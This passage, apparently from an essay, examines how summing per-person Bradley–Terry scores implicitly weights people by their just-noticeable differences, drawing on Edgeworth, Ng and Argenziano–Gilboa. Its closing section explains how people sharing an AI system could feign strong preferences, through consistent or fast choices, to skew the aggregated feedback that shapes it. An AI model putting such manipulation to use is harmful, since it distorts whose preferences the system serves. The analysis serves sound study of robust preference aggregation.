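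*Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) derives this principle from an axiom about majorities. Roughly, if at least half the people prefer *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*, then *x* is better for society. Suppose a change raises Ana's utility by slightly more than one noticeable step and lowers Ben's by slightly less than one. Ana prefers the change and Ben doesn't notice it, so society should approve. The same holds with Ana and Ben swapped, so a step for one can't be worth more than a step for the other.

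Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reached the same rule in a different way. They start from Luce's theory of 1956, in which a person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) exceeds a threshold *δ*. For example, someone may never be able to taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee but still have a preference between no sugar and a spoonful. The number of thresholds between two options roughly measures how far apart they are. If *x* is between four and five thresholds above *y*, and *y* is between one and two thresholds above *z*, the preference for *x* over *y* must be stronger than the preference for *y* over *z*.

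The Consistency axiom concerns changes to one person's goods while everyone else's stay the same. Society should prefer such a change exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. So if Ana gains one noticeable step, society also gains one, whatever Ben has. If Ben then gains a step, society gains another. Social welfare is therefore the total number of steps, which equals the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's *δ*. The proof covers allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart.

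Argenziano and Gilboa present this as evidence that choices alone make comparisons between people meaningful. Choices can in principle show that a change is worth two noticeable steps to Ana and one to Ben. But no choice could confirm that Ana's step matters as much as Ben's. That claim comes from the axiom, which Argenziano and Gilboa sum up as "one person, one jnd".

In a later comparison of the two derivations, Ng argues that they reach effectively the same conclusion, and that Consistency is compelling only under two restrictive conditions, that people care only about their own consumption and that public goods don't change. Ana and Ben's plans violate the second condition, since nobody can change Ana's plan without changing Ben's. Choosing one AI system for everybody violates it too. Ng would repair the axiom by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods, but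 accepts that consumer choices would then no longer be enough.

### What adding Bradley–Terry scores assumes

Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person separately and adds up the scores has already adopted Edgeworth's principle, perhaps without realising it. A person chooses the better option 75% of the time when the odds are 3 to 1, which means log-odds of 1.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility difference that produces these log-odds is 1.10 × *k*. If we take this as the person's just noticeable difference *δ*, then

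score difference = utility difference / *k* = 1.10 × (utility difference / *δ*).

A difference in fitted scores is therefore the number of noticeable steps multiplied by 1.10. The multiplier is the same for everyone, so adding scores ranks the options the same way as counting steps. A threshold of 90% would change the multiplier to 2.20 but not the ranking.

When Ana's scores tripled, her noticeable difference shrank to a third. X became worth about 8.2 steps to her instead of 2.7, so the sum switched to X. On Edgeworth's view, this switch is not a mistake. Someone who finds it absurd has to adjust the scores before adding them or use another rule. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices doesn't raise quite the same issue, because its scores are not sums of separately fitted scores.

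### Does finer discrimination mean greater welfare?

Argenziano and Gilboa defend the unit with cases in which it agrees with common moral opinion. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver may not. A hundred dollars makes a larger number of noticeable differences to a poor person's life than to a rich person's. In both cases, though, we know who has the greater need before we count any noticeable differences.

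They also give an opposing example, in which a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one are to be divided between a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the wines and the novice hardly any, so Edgeworth's rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Most people would find this unfair, particularly if the connoisseur developed a refined palate because they were rich enough to drink good wine.

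Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the unfairness comes from leaving out time. The novice could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, and society would then have two people who enjoy it. Their two-period model can be used to check when this works. Suppose *w* bottles of fine wine give the connoisseur 2 × ln(1 + *w*) steps in each period. The novice's multiplier starts at 0 instead of 2, so the wine gives the novice no steps in the first period, but drinking *w* bottles then raises the multiplier to 2 × (1 − exp(−*w*)) in the second.

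With ten bottles in each period, giving everything to the connoisseur produces 9.6 steps in total. Giving the novice three bottles in the first period and dividing the second period's wine optimally produces 11.1. With only one bottle in each period, the total is highest when the connoisseur gets both. The reply therefore works only if there is enough wine, or enough future periods, to make the lesson worthwhile, and it doesn't help a person who will never learn.

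Edgeworth accepted the unequal conclusion that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more means and more pleasure, while those with equal capacity should have equal means. He expected diminishing returns to limit the inequality, and thought that in a famine even people with unequal capacities should get equal shares. But with further assumptions about heredity, he also concluded that people below a certain capacity should have no children, though he would not sacrifice present happiness for this without "the highest scientific certainty". These conclusions are a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the measure.

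The objection is even stronger for noise in choices than for a palate. A flatmate who decides about dinner while on the phone chooses more noisily, so a sum of fitted scores gives him little weight, but the phone call doesn't make dinner matter less to him. A defender could sensibly insist on measuring noticeable differences only when people pay full attention, but that requires evidence about attention from outside the choices, and the unit was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. Easy comparisons are also a problem. If a traveller chooses a trip to Paris with an extra dollar over the same trip without it 99% of the time, the dollar counts as about four noticeable steps, while the difference between Paris and Rome may count as none.

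Much depends on whether a step measures pleasure or preference. Edgeworth treated steps in pleasure as equal, but choices reveal at most steps in preference. A person may notice a tiny difference in quality and choose the better option every time without being any happier. Ng distinguishes preference from welfare and would ultimately follow welfare where they differ, after allowing for the harm that overriding people's preferences might do.

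Ng also suggests avoiding comparisons between people in most individual decisions by adding up gains and losses in money and leaving equality to taxes and benefits. Suppose a project earns the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. If the government approves it, taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million, both groups end up $1 million better off, even though $1 million is lost in the transfer. This could justify adding up willingness to pay, but the poor benefit only if the transfer happens, and somebody still has to compare people's utilities to decide how much to redistribute in general.

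### Feigning a strong preference

So far, Ana and Ben have chosen without trying to influence the calculation. If they know that the group will add up fitted scores, Ana can gain influence by choosing more consistently than her preferences warrant. Under the Nash solution, she gains nothing by inflating every score, but she can still gain by distorting one. Ana wants X, so she could pretend that Y is barely better than no agreement by choosing Y over no agreement only 69% of the time. This produces the same score of 0.8 as distraction did, and the group chooses X.

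Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) noted in *Response Times as an Indicator of Value in Individual and Strategic Choice* that how long people take to vote can reveal how strong their preferences are. If officials gave quick votes more weight, voters would have a reason to hurry. Methods that estimate average utility from response times also give fast choices more weight, so they create the same incentive.

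The best evidence on whether people exploit this comes from bargaining. In the experiments in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), a seller offered a voucher to a buyer, and only the buyer knew what it was worth to them. If the buyer rejected the first price, the seller could make one more offer, but the delay cut both sides' payoffs by a fifth. Buyers with a lot to gain from the first price found it harder to turn down, so a slow rejection suggested that the seller could keep the price high.

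Sellers understood this when they could see the times. Of 66 participants, 57 tended to make higher second offers after slower rejections. Participants earned an average of 14.1 units when making these offers, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had bargained without seeing the times.

In another experiment, with 90 people, sellers in some rounds received a message as soon as the buyer had decided, so they could see how long the decision took. At first neither side seemed to use this information. In the second half, buyers answered faster when sellers could see their response times, which made their rejections look firmer. But buyers with more to gain still took longer to reject, and after a rejection sellers earned 13.7 units with visible times and 10.7 without. A simplified version of Konovalov and Krajbich's model predicts that all buyers would answer quickly, so response times would carry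 no information, but this did not happen.

Experience doesn't seem to eliminate the signal either. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025) found that buyers and sellers on eBay took hours longer to reject good offers and to accept bad ones. The relationship between offer quality and response time was only half as strong for rejections as for acceptances, so sellers' response times revealed less when they said no. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, buyers were less likely to make a counteroffer after a slow rejection, even though the slowness suggested that the seller had been tempted.

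Konovalov and Krajbich surveyed 179 people who bargain, and 44% said they noticed how long the other side took to respond. Konovalov and Krajbich also cite a study of the television show *The Voice*, in which singers were much more likely to choose coaches who had shown interest sooner, so coaches have a reason to press their buttons early.

Konovalov and Krajbich point out that people who decide faster make more mistakes. An observer who combines choices with response times can use those mistakes to correct for the hurry, as with the hasty and cautious diners, so a person would gain nothing by hurrying in this way.

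Faking a strong preference is easy for someone who already knows what they want. The buyers faced a new value and price in every round, but a person who has decided in advance to support X can choose it instantly every time. Their choices and response times then look like those of someone with a very strong preference, so combining the two no longer exposes the pretence. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who share an AI system and know that their choices shape its behaviour might.

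If each person's choices are compared only with their own other choices, as in ResponseRank, people gain nothing by answering everything quickly. A person can seem keener on one question only by seeming less keen on others. They can still exaggerate how much a question matters to them by answering the others slowly, and unlike hurrying, this doesn't make their choices less accurate.
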